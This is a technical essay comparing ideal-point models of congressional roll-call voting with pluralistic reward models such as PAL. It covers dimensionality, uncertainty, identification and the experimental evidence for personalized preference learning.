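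Heckman and Snyder (1996), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, found more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal had, and concluded that attributes specific to particular issues matter a good deal. They thought there were too many dimensions for the median-voter model to describe Congress. Their method makes the probability of a yea a linear function of the legislator's position, so they can estimate it with factor analysis, a standard technique that requires relatively little computation. To make the function linear, they assume that the difference between the two errors is uniformly distributed. Poole objects that the difference between two independent errors drawn from the same distribution can never be uniform, so the model has no intuitive basis in how legislators choose. This is a fair criticism of the derivation, but it does not show that the extra dimensions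 are an artifact.

Part of the disagreement is about which votes to analyze together. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) looked at individual bills and policy areas and found that voting on most major bills has several dimensions, even though one dimension often seems sufficient for a whole Congress.

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, offer an explanation for why voting in a whole Congress can appear to have so few dimensions. They simulated legislatures of 101 members in two parties, with up to 20 true dimensions. Within each party, positions varied independently on every dimension. The parties' averages differed on one to four dimensions, by an amount the researchers changed from run to run. The members then voted on randomly placed proposals, by rules close to those W-NOMINATE assumes,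 and the researchers ran W-NOMINATE on the votes.

When the parties did not differ, the results resembled those for the real Senate only if there were one to three true dimensions. When the parties were about three standard deviations apart on the dimensions that divided them, even 15 true dimensions produced results much like those for the real Senate, with one dimension explaining most of the votes and further ones adding little. That gap is not extreme. Aldrich and colleagues estimate that the parties were three or four standard deviations apart in the Senate of 1959–1960, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War.

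A rough calculation with their setup shows how this happens. If the parties are 4 apart on each of four dimensions and do not differ on the other eleven, their centers are 8 apart. Along a random direction in the 15-dimensional space, the gap is typically about 2, and the members of each party have a standard deviation of 1. If a proposal divides the chamber halfway between the parties, about 85% of each party is therefore on its own side. The members who cross over differ from one proposal to the next, because each proposal involves a different mix of issues. As a result, party explains a large part of every vote, while each of the other dimensions explains a little of some votes.

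Aldrich and colleagues suggest analyzing each party separately. In their simulations, this largely removed the effect of polarization and gave a good idea of the true number of dimensions. In the Senate from 1945 to 2010, voting seemed to become more one-dimensional over time when they analyzed all senators together, but they found little sign of this trend within the parties. They conclude that the parties probably moved apart while the underlying disagreements stayed about as complex. Civil rights and abortion were not originally part of the main dimension but now are, possibly because the parties took opposite sides on them.

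The comparison is suggestive, but Aldrich and colleagues do not present it as a formal test. In the simulations, votes that divide a party came up at random, whereas real party leaders can influence what reaches the floor. A poor one-dimensional fit within a party could also result from noisier voting, so the improvement from adding a second dimension is better evidence of extra dimensions than the fit of the first. Party alone does not explain senators' positions, since their positions relative to others in their own party are quite stable over time.

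Choosing the number of dimensions is a matter of judgment. More dimensions always explain more of the votes, and with enough of them the fit is perfect, as it was for rankings. Aldrich and colleagues accept that one or two dimensions predict most votes in Congress, but they object to inferring from this that legislators have only one or two things in mind. The same caution seems right for a reward model whose users fall into two groups that disagree about several things. A single axis might predict most of their choices, but it could fail on a response that gives one group what it wants on one issue and the other group what it wants on another.

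### Uncertainty and protest votes

A fitted position without a margin of error can be misleading. When Clinton and colleagues analyzed the Senate of 1999–2000, they found a 98% probability that Susan Collins was the median senator. They were much less sure who was 33rd from the left, the senator whose vote decides whether a Democratic president's veto survives. Twenty-two senators had some chance of holding that place. The estimate of the 33rd senator's location was still quite precise, presumably because many senators were close together there.

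Simulations of this kind are slow. Seo, Lee and colleagues found in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (2026) that a standard Bayesian program took nearly an hour with 400 legislators and 800 bills. Another way to find the margin of error, the parametric bootstrap, is also slow. It generates many new sets of votes from the fitted model, estimates the positions again from each set and measures how much they vary. The 2026 method uses the logit version of the model and calculates standard errors from how sharply the fit worsens as the positions move away from their best values. It makes this calculation manageable by rewriting the logistic curve in an exactly equivalent form, whereas an earlier fast method approximated the curve.

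In simulations with 400 legislators and 1,000 bills, the new method's 95% intervals contained the true position close to 95% of the time. For most legislators, the earlier method's intervals contained it much less often. On House votes from 2013–2014, the new standard errors closely matched bootstrap standard errors. They were larger for legislators who had missed many votes and for those far from the center. Larger errors are expected for extreme legislators because few dividing points lie near them. Most of their votes are easy to predict from a wide range of positions, so those votes provide little information about which position is right.

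These standard errors are valid only if the model is correct. If legislators vote for reasons other than distance, an estimate can have a small standard error and still be wrong. For example, progressive Democrats such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sometimes vote with conservative Republicans against their own party's bills because the bills do not go far enough for them. NOMINATE ranked her as more conservative than 69% of the Democrats in the House of 2019–2020.

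Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, deal with this by adding a separate term $g$ for each legislator's vote on each bill:

$$P(\text{yea}) = \Phi(b'x - a + g)$$

If $g$ were unrestricted, the model could fit any vote without using the legislator's position. The method therefore adds a fixed penalty for every nonzero $g$. For most votes, $g$ stays at zero and the model works as before. When a vote is so far from the model's prediction that a nonzero $g$ improves the fit by more than the penalty, $g$ accounts for the mismatch, and the vote no longer pulls the legislator's estimated position toward the center.

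The researchers tested this on simulated votes on 1,455 bills, reversing up to 80 votes for each of four extreme Democrats. With 80 reversals, the conventional method placed these four too close to the center by more than 0.6, on a scale where the standard deviation is about 1. The new method was off by at most 0.2. On real votes from the 2019–2020 House, it moved Ocasio-Cortez from the 47.5th percentile to about the 3rd, counting all members from the most liberal.

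That is closer to her stated policies, but the method does not show that her votes were protests. It assumes that votes that fit a legislator's general pattern are sincere and that rare, badly fitting ones are not. A legislator with sincere but unusual views on a few bills would produce the same data, as would one who cares about a second dimension that the model omits. In either case, $g$ would remove real preferences from the estimate.

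## Reward models that place users and responses in one space

Political scientists have to estimate the positions of legislators and bills together from votes alone. Developers of reward models already have an embedding of every response, but they don't know the users' positions or the right way to measure distance. For example, two responses may have very different embeddings because they are in different languages, while a difference in tone that matters a lot to users may hardly change the embedding.

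### From a known distance to a learned one

Most methods for finding an ideal point from comparisons used straight-line distance, which gives every feature the same importance and doesn't let features interact. As an example of interaction, Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, describe a shopper who wants one material in a $50 shoe and another in a $200 shoe. They used a Mahalanobis distance instead, whose square is $(x-a)'M(x-a)$, where $x$ is an item, $a$ is an ideal point and the matrix $M$ weights and mixes the features. Their method takes the items' positions as known and estimates both $M$ and one user's ideal point from that user's comparisons. The problem is manageable because the term $a'Ma$ appears in both squared distances and cancels, as the square of the ideal point does in the roll-call model.

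With $d$ features, $M$ has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, which is a lot to learn from one person. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, therefore assumed that all users share one $M$ and differ only in their ideal points. With 100 features, $M$ has 5,050 free entries and each ideal point has 100. Even if users could report exactly how much closer one item is than another, a single user would have to answer at least 5,150 questions, while 1,000 users would need about 105 each. Canal and colleagues proved that for ordinary choices too, with enough users, the number of comparisons per user grows with $d$ instead of $d^2$. They also tested the model on 48 people's preferences among 37 colors. A learned $M$ predicted the choices much better than straight-line distance in a standard color space, and it gave most weight to lightness. Below about 20 comparisons per person, a shared $M$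 did slightly better than a separate one for each person. With many more comparisons, separate ones did better, which suggests that people did not all measure distance in exactly the same way.

### PAL-A

Chen and colleagues replaced the matrix with a neural network and built every user's ideal point from a few shared prototypes. Their framework, PAL (pluralistic alignment), has two versions. In PAL-A, a network $f$ maps the embeddings of a prompt and a response to a single point in a new space. All users share $f$, so two responses that are similar for one user are similar for everyone.

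User $i$ has an ideal point $a_i$, which is a mixture of $K$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

$$a_i = w_{i1}p_1 + \dots + w_{iK}p_K = Pw_i$$

The user weights $w_{i1}, \dots, w_{iK}$ are never negative and sum to one. The same network $f$ then maps the ideal point into the new space, as if it were the embedding of an imaginary prompt and response. If $x$ stands for a real prompt and response, its score for the user is

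$$s_i(x) = -\lVert f(x) - f(a_i) \rVert^2$$

A higher score is better, as with the utilities in the earlier examples. Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign and call the squared distance itself the reward, so the response with the *lower* reward wins in their formulas. They remark in a footnote to the paper's 2024 preprint that this reward could be thought of as a cost instead. With the minus sign, the chance that the user prefers $x$ to $y$ is $h(s_i(x) - s_i(y))$, where $h$ is a rising curve such as the logistic curve.

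Suppose the prototypes on the line from brief to detailed responses are at 0 and 1, and $f$ leaves every position unchanged. Of the two users in the earlier example, the one with weights 0.8 and 0.2 then has an ideal point at 0.2, and the one with weights 0.1 and 0.9 has an ideal point at 0.9. The model can't accurately place a third user who wants more detail than the response at 1 offers, and can at best put that user at 1. With three prototypes, all ideal points lie in the triangle between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to new users who fall outside the region its prototypes span.

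PAL-A mixes the prototypes and then applies $f$, which generally changes positions. If $f$ is nonlinear, a user with equal weights on two prototypes may not be halfway between them in the space where the model measures distance. A weight of 0.8 is then hard to interpret as placing the user 80% of the way to a prototype.

### PAL-B

PAL-A gives a user the same ideal point for every prompt. In PAL-B, the prototypes are functions of the prompt. Each prototype $g_k$ is a network that takes the prompt $c$ and returns a vector of length one. The user's own vector is again a mixture, and the score is its dot product with the response:

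$$z_i(c) = w_{i1}g_1(c) + \dots + w_{iK}g_K(c), \qquad s_i(x) = f(x)'z_i(c)$$

Here $x$ is the response alone, and $f(x)$ also has length one, so this score ranks responses by their distance to $z_i(c)$. One prototype could favor short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for a story, while the user's weights stay the same for both prompts.

With the score as written above, a higher value means a better response. The published formula subtracts the two dot products in the order that suits distances, so, read literally, it favors the response with the lower dot product. This makes no substantive difference, because training can reverse the direction of every $g_k$.

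Suppose the two prototypes for a prompt are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 has the vector $(0.8, 0.2)$. A response at $(1, 0)$ scores 0.8, one at $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0.64 and one at $(0, 1)$ scores 0.2. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so with a plain logistic curve the model can't assign any choice a probability above 88% unless the developer multiplies the scores by a constant.

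Equal weights can mean different things in the two versions. If two prototypes in PAL-B point in opposite directions, a user with equal weights on them has a vector of zero, so the model treats this user as indifferent among all responses to the prompt. In PAL-A with an $f$ that doesn't bend the space, a user with equal weights wants the midpoint between the prototypes and dislikes both extremes.

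Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They got PAL-A to work competitively in most settings, but say it may take more engineering effort.

### Training the model and adding a user

Training starts with random values for the networks, prototypes and user weights. At each step, the program draws a small batch of comparisons, each labeled with the user who made it. For each comparison, it uses that user's weights to mix the prototypes, scores both responses and calculates a loss, which is large if the rejected response scored higher. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Every user's comparisons change $f$ and the prototypes, but only a user's own comparisons directly change that user's weights. The program passes the weights through the softmax function to keep them positive and make them sum to one.

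Suppose the user at 0.2 chooses the response at 1 over the one at 0.5. The scores are −0.64 and −0.09, so PAL-A with a logistic curve gives this choice a probability of 37%. Changing the user's weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3 moves the ideal point to 0.3 and raises the probability to 39%. Moving a prototype to the right or changing $f$ could also raise it, but this would affect other users. In their experiment with text summaries, Chen and colleagues set the learning rate for user weights 50 times as high as the rate for the small networks they added, and about 500 times as high as the rate for the underlying language model.

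Each version comes in two sizes. In the "Large" models, training also changes the language model that produces the embeddings. In the "Tiny" models, the language model stays fixed, and training changes only the small networks on top of it, the prototypes and the weights. A Tiny model takes much less compute to train, but how well it works depends on whether the existing embeddings contain the information users care about.

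For a new user, PAL keeps $f$ and the prototypes fixed and learns only the user's $K$ weights, starting from random values and using a few comparisons. The weights sum to one, so with two prototypes PAL has only one number to learn. It can give a user who has made no comparisons the average of the existing users' weights. PAL can adapt to a person quickly because it learns so few numbers, but a new user can differ from earlier ones only in ways that the prototypes already cover.

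### The linear case and the number of comparisons

If $f$ only multiplies its input by a matrix $A$, PAL-A becomes a version of the model that Canal and colleagues studied. The squared distance from an item $x$ to the ideal point is

$$\lVert Ax - Aa \rVert^2 = (x-a)'A'A(x-a) = (x-a)'M(x-a), \qquad M = A'A$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so learning $f$ is the same as learning a metric. Now take the difference between the squared distances to two items $x$ and $y$. The term $a'Ma$ cancels, and substituting $a = Pw$ gives

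$$x'Mx - y'My - 2(x-y)'MPw = x'Mx - y'My + (x-y)'Qw, \qquad Q = -2MP$$

All users share $M$ and $Q$, but each has their own $w$. Different combinations of prototypes and weights can produce the same product $Qw$. If the embeddings have $D$ coordinates, Canal and colleagues' method learns $D$ numbers for each user, whereas PAL learns only $K$, one weight per prototype. With 1,000 coordinates and five prototypes, PAL learns 5 numbers per user instead of 1,000.

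Chen and colleagues proved a bound that reflects this saving. Suppose $N$ users each make $m$ comparisons. The expected loss of the fitted model exceeds that of the best model of the same kind by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nm}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The three terms in the numerator come from $M$, from $Q$ and from the users' weights. When $N$ is at least of order $D^2$, the bound simplifies to $\sqrt{K/m}$, so each user needs a number of comparisons of order $K$. Without prototypes, the corresponding number is of order $D$.

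The proof assumes a linear $f$, fewer prototypes than users or coordinates, a bounded loss function and limits on the size of $M$ and $Q$. It also assumes that the two items in each comparison are independent random points, spread evenly over a sphere in the embedding space. Two responses to the same prompt hardly fit this assumption, since they usually share a topic.

The condition on the number of users is also hard to meet. For embeddings with 768 coordinates, a common length, $D^2$ is about 590,000, while Chen and colleagues trained on ten users in the summary experiment. The method could still have worked there, because an upper bound can be loose. But the theorem is more useful for understanding where the saving comes from than for predicting the accuracy of any particular model. It also compares the fitted model only with the best one of its kind, which may itself be poor if real tastes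 are not mixtures of $K$ prototypes.

For new users, the bound has two parts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

This result also requires that new users come from the same population as the earlier ones. More comparisons per person reduce only the second part. The first part falls only as more people are included in training. A few users may not reveal all the kinds of taste in a population, however many questions they answer.

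### Experiments with constructed disagreement

Chen and colleagues first tested PAL-A on simulated users whose ideal points they knew. In one test, 100 users belonged to three groups in a plane, and each user made 100 comparisons. Accuracy on new pairs was 72% with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. With two prototypes, one ended up near one of the true groups and the other roughly halfway between the remaining two. In a related simulation, about 40 comparisons from a new user were enough to predict that user's choices about as accurately as those of the training users. In the preprint, they also report that extra prototypes can lower accuracy when there are too few comparisons per user.

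A second test used statements that matched certain personas, such as someone interested in art or in math. Each persona had 10,000 artificial users, who agreed with a statement only if it matched their persona. With enough comparisons, accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes approached the number of personas.

The main test on text used a dataset of Reddit post summaries that Xinyu Li and colleagues had prepared for their own method, personalized DPO. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and the personalized version adds a learned vector for each user or cluster of users. The dataset contains pairs of summaries shown to the ten workers who had given the most feedback. Their preferences in the dataset depend on length, with a majority preferring the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. For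 new users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70% of them to the "longer" group and the rest to the "shorter" group, and relabeled their choices to match. They then gave PAL ten comparisons from each new user.

| Model | Users in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-B Large, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| PAL-A Large, two prototypes | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B Tiny, two prototypes | 79.5% | 74.9% |
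| PAL-B Large, one prototype | 60.0% | not reported |
| Personalized DPO, one vector per user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Personalized DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |

For users seen in training, PAL-B Large and personalized DPO perform similarly, although PAL-B Large has about 350 million parameters and the DPO models have 6.7 billion. The gap is large for new users, and much of it arises because PAL was given ten of each new user's choices to learn from, while personalized DPO treats all new users alike. With 100 choices instead of ten, PAL-B Large improved only from 91.6% to 92.0%. This is unsurprising, because with two prototypes it had only one number to learn per user, and that number only had to express whether the user prefers longer or shorter summaries.

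PAL-A, the version that measures distance to a fixed ideal point, did much worse on new users than on those in training, and 100 comparisons per user raised its accuracy only to 74.4%. The test was also an odd one for an ideal-point model, because a user who always picks the longer summary has no ideal length. PAL can fit such a user by placing the ideal point beyond the longest summaries, so a good fit on this test is not evidence that people have a best value.

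The 2024 preprint includes a less encouraging result that the final paper omits. Chen and colleagues used PAL-A on a trimmed version of the Reddit data, which they listed under real datasets rather than partly artificial ones. Accuracy for users in training was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, compared with 61.7% for the method of Li and colleagues. If the labels were the workers' own choices, as the heading suggests, there was almost nothing for additional prototypes to capture. The workers had followed a strict rubric, and the organizers had kept only those who agreed with them often enough, so little disagreement may have remained in the data.

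PAL also works on images. Pick-a-Pic is a dataset of more than 500,000 choices between two AI-generated pictures for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues trained PAL-B Tiny on fixed embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and compared it with PickScore, an earlier reward model with nearly a billion parameters. On the first version of the dataset, PAL-B predicted the preferred picture for 71.1% of the pairs and PickScore for 71.9%. On the part of the second version's test set that did not overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL-B scored 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. PAL-B's score rose to 70.5% when it was trained on the second version.

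One prototype was enough for this, but Chen and colleagues chose that number in advance and did not test more. They thought that the strict rubrics behind the dataset might have hidden people's own tastes. More than one user had labeled 12,487 of the training pairs, and users disagreed on only 701 of these. With a single prototype, every user has a weight of one and gets the same scores, so the model is an ordinary reward model with an unusual design. It got about 30% of the choices wrong. If the pairs that several people labeled are typical, differences in taste can explain only a small part of those errors.

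Because the dataset had so little disagreement, the researchers added some to create Pick-a-Filter. They split 234 Pick-a-Pic users into two equal groups, assigned one a preference for cold colors and the other a preference for warm colors, and tinted some of the images to match. In half of the tinted pairs, they applied the group's preferred color to the image the user had chosen. In the other half, they applied the opposite color to the rejected image. When they tinted every pair this way, PAL-B predicted 95.2% of the choices correctly. The comparison model, which was PAL with a single prototype according to the project page by Chen and colleagues, reached 75.4%.

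The experiment's design largely explains the size of that gap. Given a user's group, the tint alone is enough to predict which image the user prefers, so perfect accuracy was possible in principle. A model that gives everyone the same scores gets little help from the tint, because blue marks the preferred image in one group and the rejected image in the other. It has to rely mostly on the content of the images, and its 75.4% accuracy is not far above PAL-B's accuracy on the original images.

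When researchers construct the disagreement in a dataset, they know the right answer. They can check whether a model recovers the groups without labels, how many comparisons it needs and what goes wrong when it has too few prototypes. But they have also decided in advance that there are two groups, that one visible feature separates them and that everyone follows the rule. Real users may contradict themselves, differ in dozens of small ways or not form groups at all. High accuracy on Reddit summaries or tinted images therefore doesn't show whether a few prototypes would describe the users of a chatbot.

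### PAL on real users' choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compares a reimplementation of PAL with other methods on choices that people had made for themselves. Some of the choices came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The rest came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people from many countries, focused on values and controversial opinions.

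To find cases in which personal taste could matter, they kept only users with at least five comparisons, had a language model select questions that reasonable people might want answered differently, and removed pairs on which five language models all agreed. This left 131 users from Chatbot Arena, with a median of 7 comparisons each, and about 720 from PRISM, with a median of 22. They set aside half of the users for testing. A method could learn from the first 70% of each test user's comparisons and then had to predict the rest.

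The table shows the results with language models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Variational preference learning, another personalized method, calculates a vector for each user from some of their choices and feeds it to the reward model. The last row shows an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
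| Variational preference learning | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| One reward model for everyone | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

The margins of error are nearly 6 points for Chatbot Arena and nearly 2 for PRISM. PAL did better than guessing, but its lead over variational preference learning on Chatbot Arena was within the margin of error, and it was clearly behind that method on PRISM with the larger model. The model without personalization beat PAL by 5 to 12 points, even though Ryan and colleagues had selected the data to make personalization matter.

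The models were trained under unequal conditions. The ordinary reward model learned from the unfiltered data, which included about 23,000 comparisons for Chatbot Arena, while the filtered set had only 1,338, including those for testing. The ordinary model's language model was also fine-tuned, while PAL's was kept fixed. In the Reddit experiment, PAL-B with a fixed language model had been 13 points less accurate than the fully trained version for users seen in training. Ryan and colleagues used two prototypes throughout and scored responses with a dot product, so their results provide little evidence about PAL-A or larger values of $K$.

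Still, the comparison matters to a developer who has many preference judgments overall but few from each person. A good estimate of what most people like may then be more useful than a rough estimate of how one person differs from them. A result from the paper's own method, which generates a short description of each user's tastes and adds it to the prompt, also supports this. Combining these descriptions with the ordinary reward model changed accuracy by less than the margin of error.

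Ryan and colleagues did not report results for a version of PAL with one prototype. Comparing PAL with that version, on the same data and with the same fixed language model, would have shown how much of PAL's accuracy came from the user weights.

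## Which parts of a fitted space the data determine

Two teams could fit the same model to the same votes and produce maps that give legislators different coordinates and different nearest neighbors but predict every vote equally well. More votes would not help to choose between the maps. For roll calls, political scientists know exactly how much a modeller has to fix by convention. In a reward model, an encoder (the network that turns text into an embedding) computes each response's position, which removes some of this freedom. But each user makes so few comparisons that other parts of the space can remain undetermined.

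### Stretching, rotating and reflecting a map

In the roll-call model, a legislator at $x$ votes yea with probability $\Phi(b'x - a)$, so the ideal point matters only through the dot product $b'x$. Suppose someone multiplies every ideal point by an invertible matrix $R$ and every vote direction $b$ by the transposed inverse of $R$. As Clinton and colleagues point out, the two changes cancel:

$$\tilde x = Rx, \qquad \tilde b = (R^{-1})'b, \qquad \tilde b'\tilde x = b'R^{-1}Rx = b'x$$

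Adding the same vector $t$ to every ideal point makes no difference either, as long as each threshold $a$ rises by $b't$.

In an example with three legislators and two bills, the tax bill has $b = (1, 0)$, the immigration bill has $b = (0, 2)$, and both have $a = 1$. The second map multiplies each legislator's second coordinate by 4 and divides the second coordinate of each $b$ by 4.

| Legislator | First map | Second map | Yea on taxes | Yea on immigration |
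|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 16% | 16% |
| B | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 84% | 16% |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 16% | 84% |

Both maps give the same probabilities, but A's nearest colleague is C on the first and B on the second. Rotating either map would also leave the probabilities unchanged, but its axes would no longer separate taxes from immigration.

Stretching a map changes the distances the model starts from, but the stretched map can still give the same votes. Nobody observes where the outcomes of a vote lie, so we can move them to compensate. If the noise $\sigma$ is 1, the immigration outcomes have second coordinates of 0 and 1 on the first map, and second coordinates of 1.875 and 2.125 give the same votes on the second. After any such change, legislators on a straight line stay on one, someone halfway between two colleagues stays halfway, and everyone stays on the same side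 of each vote's dividing line.

In $d$ dimensions, $R$ has $d^2$ entries and $t$ has $d$, so the modeller has to settle $d(d+1)$ numbers. Clinton and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by one of them, Douglas Rivers, which showed that this requires $d(d+1)$ linearly independent restrictions on the ideal points. Fixing the positions of $d+1$ legislators supplies these restrictions, since each position has $d$ coordinates. On a line, one could place Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at +1. In a plane, the modeller has to fix three legislators who do not all lie on one line.

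In one dimension, giving the ideal points a mean of zero and a variance of one also supplies two restrictions, but the model fits equally well if left and right are swapped and every $b$ changes sign. A simulation that switched between the two versions would average everyone's position to about zero, so researchers also need a rule, such as placing a known liberal on the left. In two dimensions, requiring zero means, unit variances and uncorrelated coordinates supplies five of the six restrictions needed, leaving the angle of rotation undetermined.

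A Bayesian program will produce positions even without enough restrictions to identify them, because it starts from a prior distribution. Clinton and colleagues note that the data are then informative only about the identified parameters, so the prior determines the rest. Conventions also limit what a study can find. If researchers place Kennedy at −1 in two Congresses, they can't discover that he moved.

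### Kalandrakis's theorem

Rivers's conditions identify the ideal points only if the assumed model of how legislators vote is correct. *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* (Clinton 2012) explains that votes reveal only the preferences that would produce them under that model. If party leaders put pressure on a legislator, the estimate is the sum of the legislator's own ideal point and the effect of the pressure. An estimate of 0.6 could come from an ideal point of 0.6 with no pressure, or from an ideal point of 0.4 with pressure that adds 0.2, and the votes alone can't show which.

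All the usual models assume that utility is symmetric, so that equal steps in opposite directions from the ideal point are equally bad. Kalandrakis (2006), in *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, asked what can be learned from votes without this assumption, and published a more general treatment as *Rationalizable voting* (Kalandrakis, 2010). He assumes that each vote is a choice between two options in a space, and that legislators always vote for the option they prefer. Each legislator's utility must be strictly concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak and falls faster and faster away from it. It may fall faster on one side than on the other, and its shape may differ between legislators. He also treats the locations of the options as unknown.

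Under these premises, votes contain no information about ideal points. For any set of legislators' ideal points and any table of yeas and nays, there is a placement of the options, the same for everyone, and a concave utility for each legislator that together reproduce every vote exactly. This is true even in one dimension.

Suppose a legislator chooses −1 in a vote between options at −1 and 1, and 2 in a vote between options at −2 and 2. With symmetric utility, the first choice requires an ideal point below 0 and the second requires one above 0, so no ideal point fits. An asymmetric utility can fit both votes, for example one with values −6, −1, 0, −2 and −5 at the positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. This curve is concave, since from its peak at 0 it falls by 1 and then 5 on the left, and by 2 and then 3 on the right. An ideal point at 0.9 would also work if the curve fell very steeply to the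 right of it.

The general construction puts each pair of options outside the previous pair, with the legislators in the middle. The option a legislator rejected then lies beyond all the options from earlier pairs, so the legislator's utility there can always be made as low as necessary. The result doesn't depend on far-fetched positions for both options, since at least one option in each vote can lie between the leftmost and rightmost legislators if the ideal points all differ. The result also usually survives small changes in the positions.

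Kalandrakis illustrated this with six senators from the 108th Congress, which held 675 roll calls in his data. He placed the most left-wing and the most right-wing of them together on the far left, and the two most moderate on the far right. With suitable options and utilities, these positions still fit all 675 votes. He concluded that the votes alone do not establish that Senator Nickles is to the right of Senator Dole. The votes do show which senators vote alike, because that only summarizes the votes and requires no theory about ideal points.

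When the positions of the options are known, a person's choices limit where their ideal point can be. On a line, the option a person rejects can't lie between their ideal point and the option they chose. The chatbot user who prefers the response at 0 to the one at 0.5 must therefore have an ideal point below 0.5. If utility falls with squared distance, the ideal point must be below 0.25. Some combinations of choices are impossible for any ideal point. For example, a person with a concave utility can't prefer 0 to 0.4 and also 1 to 0.6, because their utility would have to fall and then rise again.

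An analyst may know only that the same option appeared in two votes, for example because a bill that passed became the status quo. In one dimension, this knowledge can rule out some voting records. Kalandrakis proved that in two or more dimensions it does not restrict the ideal points, provided no legislator's votes form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. One can place the options around the legislators so that none lies inside the shape formed by the others, and concave utilities can then produce any ranking of the options. Kalandrakis suggests keeping this result in mind when interpreting the common finding that two dimensions fit congressional votes.

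### Is symmetry a reasonable assumption?

Political scientists could reply that they have no reason to expect lopsided utilities. Under the theorem, fitting an arbitrary map may require a different utility curve for each legislator, tuned to hundreds of votes. A model with one simple curve for everyone is easier to believe, especially when it fits most votes and gives positions that match what people know about the legislators.

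An asymmetry that everyone shares may also come from the choice of scale. The earlier reader who wants 300 words, and would rather have 400 than 200, has asymmetric preferences if we measure length in words. But 400 is 1.33 times 300, while 300 is 1.5 times 200. If we measure length by ratios instead, 400 is nearer to 300 than 200 is, so a symmetric utility can fit. We then need to assume only that some scale exists on which everyone's utility is symmetric, which is weaker than assuming symmetry on a scale chosen in advance.

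In *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) fitted a mixture of the squared-distance utility and NOMINATE's bell curve, and let the votes determine the proportions. The result was very close to the bell curve for almost the entire history of the US Congress, but the choice between the two curves had relatively little effect on the ideal points. They also mention experiments in which people judged how similar lights or sounds were, and the reported similarity fell off in a regular way with distance.

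This is encouraging about the choice between two symmetric curves, but it does not test whether the curve should be symmetric. The researchers in the experiments also knew how bright the lights were, while roll-call analysts have to estimate where the options are. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it much easier to fit almost any curve by moving the options. And as Kalandrakis argues, estimated positions can't validate the method just by agreeing with what we already believed.

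Assuming symmetry seems a sensible default for a map of Congress, where journalists and interest groups provide some independent knowledge of legislators' positions. The assumption is harder to defend as a basis for surprising claims about one legislator. Outside information about the options would help more than additional votes. Kalandrakis proposes asking experts to place the bills, and if the space is a line, it may be enough for them to put the options in order.

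### Fixed features and learned positions

A reward model already has some of this outside information, because an encoder supplies a position for every response. How much this information helps depends on whether training can change those positions.

The first case is a model with fixed embeddings that learns only a metric $M$ and an ideal point for each user. From here on, $x$ and $y$ are again responses and $a$ is an ideal point. As in the linear version of PAL, the squared distance from $x$ to $a$ minus the squared distance from $y$ to $a$ is $x'Mx - y'My + (x-y)'v$, where $v = -2Ma$.

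The responses can no longer be rotated, because their coordinates are given. Stretching is also ruled out, because $M$ and those coordinates determine the thresholds too, whereas in a roll-call model each vote has its own threshold that can change to offset a change in the map.

The choices depend on the ideal point only through $v$. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, note that one can calculate $a$ from $v$ if $M$ is invertible. If $M$ gives some direction no weight, the ideal point could be anywhere along it. For example, if the two features are length and language and $M$ gives language no weight, users at $(0.3, 5)$ and $(0.3, -5)$ make identical choices. If the weight is very small, small errors in $v$ become large errors in the ideal point. With a weight of 0.01 on language, an error of 0.1 in that coordinate of $v$ becomes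 an error of 5 in the ideal point.

A similar problem arises when the responses vary in only some directions. Suppose all responses lie on a horizontal line and the user's ideal point is somewhere above it. With straight-line distance, the user's height adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it cancels when responses are compared. Wang and colleagues prove that for any Mahalanobis distance there is a "phantom" ideal point, within the directions in which the responses vary, that produces exactly the same choices. It need not be directly below the real one. If $M$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, a user at $(0.3, 1)$ chooses among responses on the horizontal axis as if their ideal point were at 0.8. The phantom point is enough to pick the best response on the line, but if the chatbot later produces responses off the line, it doesn't show in which direction the user would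 prefer them to move.

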